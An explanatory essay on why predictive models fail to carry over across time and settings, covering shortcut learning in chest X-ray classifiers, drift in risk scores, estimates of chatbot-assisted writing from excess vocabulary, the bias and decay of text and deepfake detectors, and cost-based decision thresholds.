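Studies of systems in use are also hard to interpret because a useful warning changes the outcome. Suppose a system correctly gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of collapse, and nurses who see the warning prevent 10 of the 20 expected collapses. The ratio of observed to expected collapses (O/E) is then 0.5, so the system appears to overstate risk by a factor of two, even though it was right about what would have happened without the warning.

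Recent tests of frozen models on survey data, where no doctor acts on the score, avoid this. The most informative is *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, from 2026, which built a score on answers given in 2015 and applied it to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, and the slope within about 0.01 of 1. The percentages in the table come from adding the study's reported changes to the 2015 rate of 8.6%:

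| Year | Attempts reported | Attempts expected from the 2015 score | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.4% | 8.9% | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 8.9% | 9.7% | 0.92 |
| 2021 | 10.2% | 10.0% | 1.02 |
| 2023 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 0.90 |

The score's error didn't simply grow over time, since it was largest after two years and almost gone after six. The base rate alone doesn't determine the direction of the error either. The 2015 score overestimated risk in 2023 even though attempts had become more common, because the adolescents' answers had come to look even more worrying than the rise in attempts justified. The same combination occurred on a larger scale in British heart surgery, where patients looked riskier but the risk for any given patient was lower.

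The amount of drift also varies widely. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a model of heart and circulatory disease came to overpredict over time, consistent with a fall in new cases in Britain, but that the error was not large. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026), a model of severe tooth loss fitted to a 2016 survey had an O/E of 0.79 by 2024, though its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850. On a different national survey, the same model, unchanged, had an AUC of 0.868 and an O/E of 1.35. Because the model overstated risk in the first survey and understated it in the second, no single correction to its intercept would have worked for both.

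## An X-ray classifier that learned which hospital it was in

Risk scores like EuroSCORE use features that people chose, such as age. A neural network that classifies X-rays learns its own cues from the pixels, and the people who trained it may not know what those cues are. If a cue is specific to one hospital, such as the style of lettering on its images, the network can look very accurate there and do much worse elsewhere.

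### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. According to labels taken from radiologists' written reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% (39 images) in Indiana.

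Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker. Most of its images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to radiology, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. But the program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the difference comes from the labelling.

The researchers took a convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They kept back 20% of the patients at each hospital for testing and used Indiana only as an outside test. The table gives the AUC:

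| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital networks did worse at the other large hospital than at their own. The network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but at each hospital separately it scored within a point or two of the network trained only there.

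### A rule that reads only the hospital

Two invented hospitals show how this can happen. The rule in this table ignores the patient and gives everyone the pneumonia rate of the hospital:

| | With pneumonia | Without | Risk the rule states | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 | 210 | 30% | 0.50 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 990 | 1% | 0.50 |
| Both, pooled | 100 | 1,200 | 30% or 1% | 0.86 |

Within each hospital, the rule gives every patient the same score, so it can't rank them. The pooled data contain 120,000 possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In 89,100 of these pairs, the sick patient is from A and the healthy one is from B, and the rule ranks all of those correctly. It ranks 2,100 incorrectly and ties on the other 28,800, which gives an AUC of 0.86. At a third hospital, the rule has no useful information. If the images there resemble A's, it gives every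 patient a risk of 30%, whatever the local rate.

Zech and colleagues tried the same kind of rule on their real data. It ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, and scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

Their network evidently did something similar. At the rates above, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. For the pooled AUC to reach 0.931, the network must have ranked the Mount Sinai patient higher in at least about 98% of those pairs. The networks trained at a single hospital did so in roughly 80% (NIH) and 90% (Mount Sinai). So many of these pairs could be ranked correctly without identifying the hospital, perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker, but training on both hospitals added a lot.

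A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital system, was right on 99.95% of test images from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital system without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions, on average, were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in machines or image compression could explain this.

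### Changing the gap between the hospitals

A network that can name the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. To test that, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Every set had a pneumonia rate of 5% overall, and only the split between the hospitals differed:

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
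|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the gap between the rates grew, whichever was higher, its AUC rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana.

The rise at home is convincing evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue. The fall in Indiana is less certain because it depends on 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals there overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the worst network. Zech and colleagues' reported significance tests compare each network's Indiana score with its own home score, and that gap would widen even if only the home score had changed. Still, the Indiana score dropped at every step in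 both directions, as the researchers had predicted.

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons of performance at home and outside hospitals. In two of them, both involving Indiana, the loss was not statistically significant. The NIH network went from 0.750 to 0.725 and the Mount Sinai network from 0.802 to 0.756. Those losses may be chance, but Indiana had so few cases that a real loss of 0.05 could easily go undetected, which limits these results as counter-evidence.

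The network trained on all the data from both hospitals also had the best Indiana score of the three, 0.815, even though its training most rewarded using the hospital as a cue. The larger and more varied set of images probably helped. Its Indiana score was slightly higher than its score within either home hospital. So 0.931 had overstated the network's skill at reading X-rays, and that overstatement accounts for most of the drop to 0.815.

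### Why a held-out test doesn't reveal the fault

Zech and colleagues followed standard practice. They put each patient's images in either the training data or the test data, never both, so the network couldn't score well by memorizing individual patients. They also stopped training once accuracy on a third group of patients stopped improving, which guards against fitting the quirks of individual training images.

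Testing on held-back patients could not expose the classifier's reliance on the hospital, because the Mount Sinai patients in the test set had the same tokens on their images and the same high rate of pneumonia as those in the training data. The link between hospital and pneumonia was present throughout the pooled data, so any random sample of it would contain the link too. A larger test set would only have given a more precise estimate of the inflated AUC.

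Researchers call this shortcut learning. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* credits the idea to Geirhos and colleagues and describes it as reliance on rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an extreme example, in which researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to tell from a knee X-ray whether the patient often drank beer or ate refried beans, and reached AUCs of 0.73 and 0.63. The image may well show the patient's sex or the make of the machine, and either could correlate with beer drinking in a particular group of patients, even though knees don't show what people drink.

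Scoring each hospital separately would have revealed the pneumonia network's weakness, since its score falls from 0.931 overall to 0.733 at one hospital and 0.805 at the other. But this works only for groups that somebody thinks to separate, and a network trained and used in a single hospital can also learn a shortcut. Within Mount Sinai, another network correctly identified all 6,254 images as coming from either inpatients or the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% among inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

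Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so testing there would not reveal them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network might learn to detect the tube. It would then do well at any hospital on patients who had already been treated, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

### When the hospital is worth knowing

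Knowing a patient's hospital can help predict their risk. In these data, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. If something in an image doubles the odds, a patient's probability of pneumonia rises from 34% to 51% at Mount Sinai but only from 1.2% to 2.4% at NIH. A well-calibrated network therefore has to give different probabilities for the same lungs at the two hospitals. The invented rule that uses only the hospital is perfectly calibrated at both A and B.

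But a doctor at Hospital A already knows which hospital she is in, and needs to know which of her 300 patients have pneumonia. If the network's score already includes the hospital's high rate and she doesn't realize it, she may count that rate twice. A base rate inferred from the pixels is also hard to correct for, because the size of the error can vary between images depending on the machine and the markings. A risk score that takes the hospital as an explicit input is much easier to adjust.

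### COVID-19 detectors

The worst case for this kind of shortcut is a training set in which all the sick patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another. Several early COVID-19 detectors were trained on data close to this. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar detectors to see what they had learned. The COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, largely taken from journal figures and websites. The images of patients without COVID-19 came from the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used, which predates the disease. A network could get nearly every answer right just by telling the two collections apart.

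The AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from these sources and 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from one region. The AUC fell from 0.995 on Spanish images to 0.70 on images from elsewhere. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the detectors lost about half their advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second.

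Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also appeared in a test that counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image, so different meanings of "positive" in the two datasets are unlikely to explain it.

The most direct evidence comes from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the patient without the disease from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. For the patient with COVID-19, the estimate fell only from 99.99% to 98.7%, so the marker wasn't the network's only cue.

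DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the detectors' performance. Half of that performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and they suspect that part of the rest came from cues such as the patient's sex or position, which networks can detect at any hospital. This is plausible, but they showed only that such cues are available and didn't measure how much the detectors gained from them. In an account by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, DeGrave says that doctors probably used such detectors rarely or never.

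Whether a dataset contains shortcuts seems to depend more on the choice of image sources than on the disease. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative images in four COVID-19 datasets. It found differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish COVID-19 images from one of those three, BIMCV, but took the negative images from another collection, and that pairing may have created the shortcut.

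### Larger pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network like the frozen ones in the yearbook tests, and train only the final step. The model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers called an embedding. More varied training data might make such models less dependent on any one hospital.

The embeddings still contain information about the source. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) reports that they can be used to recover which part of a dataset an image came from, though the parts were identified only by folder names, not as verified hospitals. Methods that removed source information also made the embeddings less useful for diagnosis, and the method that removed most of it reduced their usefulness the most. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi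 Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 public models by which X-rays each represents as similar. The models' agreement depended more on an image's source and the angle of the X-ray than on the patient's condition.

Neither study shows that a model's diagnosis depends on the X-ray's source. *RoentMod* comes closer, using a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the image largely unchanged. It found that foundation models used signs of other diseases as shortcuts when diagnosing a given disease, and that training on edited images removed this shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained to match X-rays with text. Classifiers built on it had a high AUC but poor calibration, and behaved in ways consistent with using chest drains and scanner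 noise as cues.

The images used for pretraining may also matter. *Source matters* compared networks pretrained on everyday photographs with networks pretrained on medical images. The two kinds classified about equally well, but the networks pretrained on everyday photographs were much more prone to pick up misleading cues. Both Zech's and DeGrave's networks were pretrained on everyday photographs.

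When outside institutions tried the 3D radiology models described in *nnFoundation* (2026), the pretrained models did better than models trained from scratch, especially where data were scarce. But each institution trained the pretrained models further on its own images. The results are therefore evidence that pretraining helps people build a local rule, but not that a finished rule would work at a new institution without further training.

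Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network of the same design as Zech's on NIH images and tested it unchanged on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Its average AUC over the findings that NIH shared with each new hospital fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. They attribute the rise to better labels, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels and a program had extracted NIH's from reports. Better labels at a new hospital can therefore raise the measured AUC even when the classifier performs worse there.

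The cut-offs carried over to Stanford much less well than the ranking did. At the threshold chosen for NIH, the network detected 42% of NIH cases of fluid in the lungs. It still ranked such cases well at Stanford, with an AUC above 0.82, but at the same threshold it detected only about one in 121.

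## Recognising machine-made text and images

Writers can find out which words make readers suspect a chatbot and then stop using them, whereas the lettering on an X-ray doesn't change because a network uses it as a cue.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue or rewrite it. Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more than people did, and by 2024 many researchers took it as a sign that a chatbot had helped to write a paper.

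### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians estimated its toll by comparing deaths with the number expected from earlier years. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to words in 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, then extended the trend to 2024. A word found in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022 would have an expected share of 1.6% in 2024. If a word had been getting rarer, they assumed its share would stay at the 2022 level.

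"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. Common words can't increase by such large multiples, but they can gain more in absolute terms. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

In 2024, 454 words appeared much more often than expected, compared with 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. The pandemic words were almost all about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", whereas the 2024 words were almost all stylistic, such as "crucial". A new research topic can explain a rise in subject words but not in style words.

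If nothing else had changed, the figure for "potential" would mean that researchers had used chatbots on at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues got a higher minimum by counting abstracts with at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%, so they put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%. The minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China and South Korea. Some of that difference may come from editing, since native speakers may be better at noticing and removing a chatbot's odd word choices.

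These figures are minimums partly because some chatbot-assisted abstracts would have contained a marker word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for this. Let q be the share of texts that contain a marker word, h the share expected without chatbots, m the share among chatbot-assisted texts, and β the share of texts that are chatbot-assisted. Then:

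q = (1 − β)h + βm

In this method, β is the share of texts written with chatbot assistance, m is the share of those texts that contain a marker word, q is the share of all texts that contain it, and h is the share expected to contain it without chatbots. Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 1, so β is at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in a collection of open-access papers contained "these", against an expected 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, were chatbot-assisted. With a large enough set of marker words, nearly every assisted text contains at least one, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of chatbot assistance in December 2025. The figure for full papers is higher because help with any one section is enough for a paper to count.

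Those estimates depend on h, the share of papers that would have contained a marker word without chatbots, which is calculated by extending the trend of 2018–2022. If 97.8% of papers contain a marker word and h is put at 80%, the estimate is 89%. If changes in people's own vocabulary had raised the true share to 90%, the right answer would be 78%. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. They also cite a publisher's survey in which over 70% of researchers said in mid-2025 that they used language models for help with writing.

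### Measuring a collection and judging a text

A word's frequency can reliably show a change across a collection of texts even when the word is a poor guide to any one of them. If 68% of the abstracts were chatbot-assisted, the figures for "these" imply that it appeared in about 58% of assisted abstracts and 33% of the others. In a collection of 10,000 abstracts, a rise from 33% to 50% is unmistakable, because chance would rarely move such a share by more than a percentage point. But as a test of a single abstract, "these" has an AUC of only about 0.63. Flagging every abstract that contained it would misidentify a third of those written without a chatbot.

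Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million full articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms and found "delve" in 0.5% of the articles from 2022 and 4.9% of those from 2024. If people's own use of the word had stayed the same, about 90% of the 2024 articles that contained it did so because of a chatbot. The word is therefore fairly strong evidence of chatbot use in those articles, but its absence from the other 95% is very weak evidence about how they were written.

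The em dash, or long dash, is another popular sign of machine-made text. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, found at least one in 4.23% of the discussion sections of medical preprints before ChatGPT's release and 11.58% afterwards. If the earlier rate had continued, more than a third of the later sections with an em dash would have had one anyway. Czuma therefore calls it an indicator for a population of papers, not a detector for single ones.

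Several marker words in a text are better evidence of machine writing than one. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that a paper with one of these words had become much more likely to contain others. Brunswik likewise advised relying on several cues, though some of these words lost their value as evidence at the same time.

### The decline of "delve"

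In March and April 2024, several papers named words that ChatGPT overused, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked such words in the abstracts of 1.29 million preprints posted between 2018 and 2024. The use of "delve", "intricate" and other well-known examples started to fall in April 2024, but the use of "significant", which Geng and Trotta had themselves identified as overused by ChatGPT, kept rising. They suggest this was because few people had noticed the paper in which they identified it, and because such a common word wouldn't make a reader suspicious.

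Thelwall and Kousha's counts from MDPI show the same split, about a year later. (Peer review probably explains some of the delay.)

| Share of articles containing | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| "intricate" | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| "underscores" | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| "crucial" | 29.8% | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |

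Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025. Anyone who judged chatbot use by "delve" alone would conclude that it had fallen by more than half, but most other evidence suggests it was still growing. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for "delve", while growth in em dash use sped up in all four collections of abstracts studied.

Estimates of how much machine-made text a collection contains can still work after a word stops being a useful sign, because researchers can look for new excess words each year. A reader who memorised a list of suspicious words in 2024 doesn't get those updates. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) repeated Kobak's method on engineering abstracts and produced an estimate of 26.9%. The five common words that best separated 2025 from 2022 were "enhance",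 "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight".

### From chatbots into speech

People may also pick up words that a chatbot uses unusually often and use them without its help. Researchers have turned to unscripted speech to test this, because a chatbot may have written any given text.

The revised analysis in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) runs to April 2026 and covers 824,634 podcast episodes in which at least two people talked and the speech sounded spontaneous. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers used a synthetic control, as Roesel did for Swedish roads, but built it from other words instead of other countries. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44%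 above this control. The word then declined, and in the last six months of data it was 15% below the control in those podcasts and 35% below in a sample from all categories. Other words common in ChatGPT's writing, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained elevated.

They also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud, and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment is good evidence that people copy a chatbot's words without meaning to, but it tracked them for only minutes.

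*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, found weaker effects. It compared about 11 million words of podcast conversation from before 2022 with about as many from after 2022. Twenty words associated with chatbots became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms barely changed. But uses of "delve" rose only from about 32 to 47, which could be chance, and "crucial" and "realm" became rarer.

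### Three ways for a cue to fade

"Delve" could have lost its value because writers avoided it, because newer models used it less, or because people adopted it themselves. Suppose that there are 1,000 texts written with a chatbot and 1,000 written without one:

| | Chatbot texts with "delve" | Unaided texts with "delve" | Chance that a text with "delve" is a chatbot text |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 10 | 91% |
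| Writers avoid the word | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| New models rarely use it | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| People adopt it | 100 | 20 | 83% |

All three are concept shifts, but they cause different mistakes. When writers avoid "delve" or models stop using it, the rule misses most of the chatbot texts it used to catch. When people adopt the word, the rule catches as many chatbot texts as before but wrongly flags more human ones. If a new model uses "delve" less than people do, the word becomes evidence of a human author, a reversal like the one Churchill met in New York.

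The growing use of chatbots can hide such a reversal. If 90% of texts are chatbot-assisted and the new model's rates apply, 82% of texts containing "delve" are chatbot-assisted. Someone who flags every text containing the word will usually be right, but less often than someone who flags texts at random, who will be right 90% of the time.

There is evidence for all three causes, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Geng and Trotta attribute the decline to writers, because it began in April 2024 and OpenAI didn't release its next major model, GPT-4o, until May. They mention another group that attributes it to GPT-4o. The timing supports Geng and Trotta's explanation, but the gap is only a month, and a company can adjust a model between major releases. Models certainly changed later. When Yakura and colleagues compared human-written abstracts with versions edited by different models,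 GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than its predecessors.

The podcasts give another reason to think that people avoided the word. If speakers had only stopped hearing it from chatbots, its use should have returned to the old level, but it fell below that. Speakers don't seem to copy a chatbot's omissions, since Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT disfavours. Avoidance therefore explains this drop better than a change of model does. The size of the drop is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the sample from all categories runs from 7% to 57% below the control.

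### When the classified respond to the rule

Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification. People who know how a rule will classify them change their features to get a better result. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the standard definition from *Strategic Classification* (2015), which describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule, and the Contestant responds by changing what the Jury will see, at some cost. The Jury therefore needs a rule that will be accurate after the response, which may differ from the rule that best fits the population before it.

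Suppose a club in the invented town wants to attract women, so it lets in anyone with long hair free and charges everyone else 10 crowns. If a wig costs 5 crowns, short-haired men will arrive in wigs, and the doorman will soon learn very little from hair length. The rule will probably last if a wig costs 50 crowns instead. How long a cue lasts therefore depends on how hard or expensive it is to change and how much people gain by changing it, and a writer can avoid one famous word with almost no effort.

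*Strategic Classification* proves that, with unrestricted costs, even finding a rule close to the best one for such a game is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it in reasonable time for every case. This holds even if the Jury knows everyone's true class in advance.

The definition fits "delve" only partly. A podcast guest who avoids the word may just not want to sound like a chatbot, and usually isn't trying to get past a detector. People who write without chatbots have the same reason to drop it, and the rule has changed their behaviour too, though they had nothing to hide.

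### Detectors and second-language writers

Automatic text detectors combine many cues instead of relying on one word. A common cue is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so their text has low perplexity, but writing by people with a small vocabulary does too.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors almost always classified the American essays correctly, but they wrongly labelled an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-made. All seven mislabelled 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one mislabelled 89. The exact figures are in Liang's later account, *Computational Approaches to Understanding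 Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025).

The two sets of essays differed in other ways besides the writers' first language, such as the writers' ages and the tasks. But simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made detectors more likely to flag them, so word choice was at least part of the cause. A school that had checked the detectors only on the American essays would have found the detectors nearly perfect. The detectors were from 2023, so the 61% shouldn't be taken as the error rate of current ones.

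A detector based on marker words could have the opposite bias. Holzwarth and colleagues found that before 2023 these words were much rarer in papers from countries where English isn't the main native language, so such a detector would have falsely accused native speakers more often. By 2025 the two groups used the words about equally often, so "invaluable" in a new paper is probably stronger evidence that a chatbot was used if the author is Korean than if the author is British.

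Detectors can also miss a change that simple word counts reveal. Geng and Trotta ran Binoculars, which they regard as one of the best text detectors, on the first 1,000 preprint abstracts of each year from 2018 to 2025. Its average score barely changed over that period, although word frequencies clearly shifted. Many of these abstracts probably mix human and machine writing, and a detector built to separate purely human from machine-made text may not detect a mixture.

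### Deepfakes from 2024

Deepfakes are images, video or audio generated or altered with AI, often to make a real person appear to say or do something. Researchers usually test detectors on deepfakes made for that purpose. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that people came across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Most of it came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

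Seven people labelled the items. They looked for the original source and for signs of manipulation, such as lips out of step with the voice, and left out any they couldn't decide on. The team's leader checked a sample, in which the two labels differed for 7% to 9% of items, mostly because one of them was "unknown".

Chandra and colleagues then tested three open-source detectors for each medium. The table averages the AUC of the three, on the tests from the detectors' original papers and on the 2024 material:

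| Medium | Older tests | 2024 material | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 89% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 97% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 92% |

The reported loss of AUC was 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the average scores of the three video detectors give a loss of about 41%. These percentages understate the damage, because the detectors lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake.

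Age is one reason, but the collection is also harder than the average online post because people tended to submit material they couldn't judge for themselves. It also includes things that were rare in older tests, such as speech over background music and videos with one fake face among several real ones.

One comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of new technology. Two of the video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, the newer kind of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other clips. Chandra and colleagues then trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection, and the gap on the remaining clips shrank to about 5%. Most of the original gap therefore arose because the detectors were unfamiliar with diffusion videos, not because such videos are harder to detect.

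The extra training also helped in general. The best open-source detectors reached an AUC of 0.82 for video, 0.92 for audio and 0.73 for images. But the training and test material both came from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on fakes from 2025.

Commercial detectors performed much better than untrained open-source ones. The best had an AUC of 0.79 for video, 0.93 for audio and 0.90 for images, and none reached 90% accuracy. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of being fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts are at least 90% accurate, but they infer this from how often their labellers agreed with one another, which doesn't show that the labellers were right.

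The problem remained in 2026. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detection system, cites a collection of generated images that had deceived people, on which leading detectors did little better than chance. It calls generated video the newest frontier.

### Readers who use chatbots every day

Some people were very good at spotting machine-made text, at least in early 2025. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles, each written by a person or generated by one of three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Five of the readers often used language models for their own writing. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though some of the generated articles were disguised. Most of the automatic detectors tested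 did clearly worse. With only 300 articles, the readers' true error rate could still be nearly 2%, which matters if an error means a false accusation.

The readers had no special training. According to their written explanations, they relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler patterns that detectors have trouble assessing. Using chatbots often probably helped because it kept showing them how current models write, so they could replace a cue like "delve" as it became less common. If so, they would judge less accurately after they stopped using chatbots, or when the text came from a model they had never used.

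The task was also simpler than the one journal editors now face, because each article was either human-written or generated, and five people read it. If 89% of biomedical papers show signs of chatbot assistance, it is more useful to ask how much of a paper a chatbot wrote. The experiment didn't test whether readers can judge that.

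## When an outdated rule is still worth using

An outdated rule may still be good enough for one decision after it has become too weak for another. Suppose a detector gives an essay an 80% chance of being a chatbot's work, and that this figure is correct. A teacher deciding whether to accuse the pupil of cheating should probably hold back, because one in five such accusations would be false. A teacher who only wants to ask the pupil a few questions about the essay can reasonably go ahead. The detector is equally accurate for both teachers, so its accuracy alone can't settle whether to act on its result.

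### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that the pupil used a chatbot. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to act against an innocent pupil than to leave that pupil alone. C_FN is the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to leave a guilty pupil alone than to act. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

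p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed cheat, the threshold for accusing a pupil is 19/20, or 95%. If missing a cheat is four times as bad as an awkward conversation with an innocent pupil, the threshold for asking questions is 1/5, or 20%. Choosing the more probable class makes sense only when the two mistakes are equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%.

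*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general formula and applies the idea to credit cards. In its example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. For a legitimate payment of $1,000, refusing is therefore $40 worse than approving. For a fraudulent one, approving is $1,020 worse than refusing. The bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 40/1,060, or 3.8%, so it should refuse one that is 96% likely to be legitimate. For a payment of $10, the threshold is 40%.

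It is easy to confuse this threshold with the ratio of the two costs. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has an example about loans in which missing a bad borrower costs five times as much as turning away a good one. A note there puts the threshold at 1/5 and cites Elkan, but his formula gives 1/6. (The odds at the threshold are 1 to 5.)

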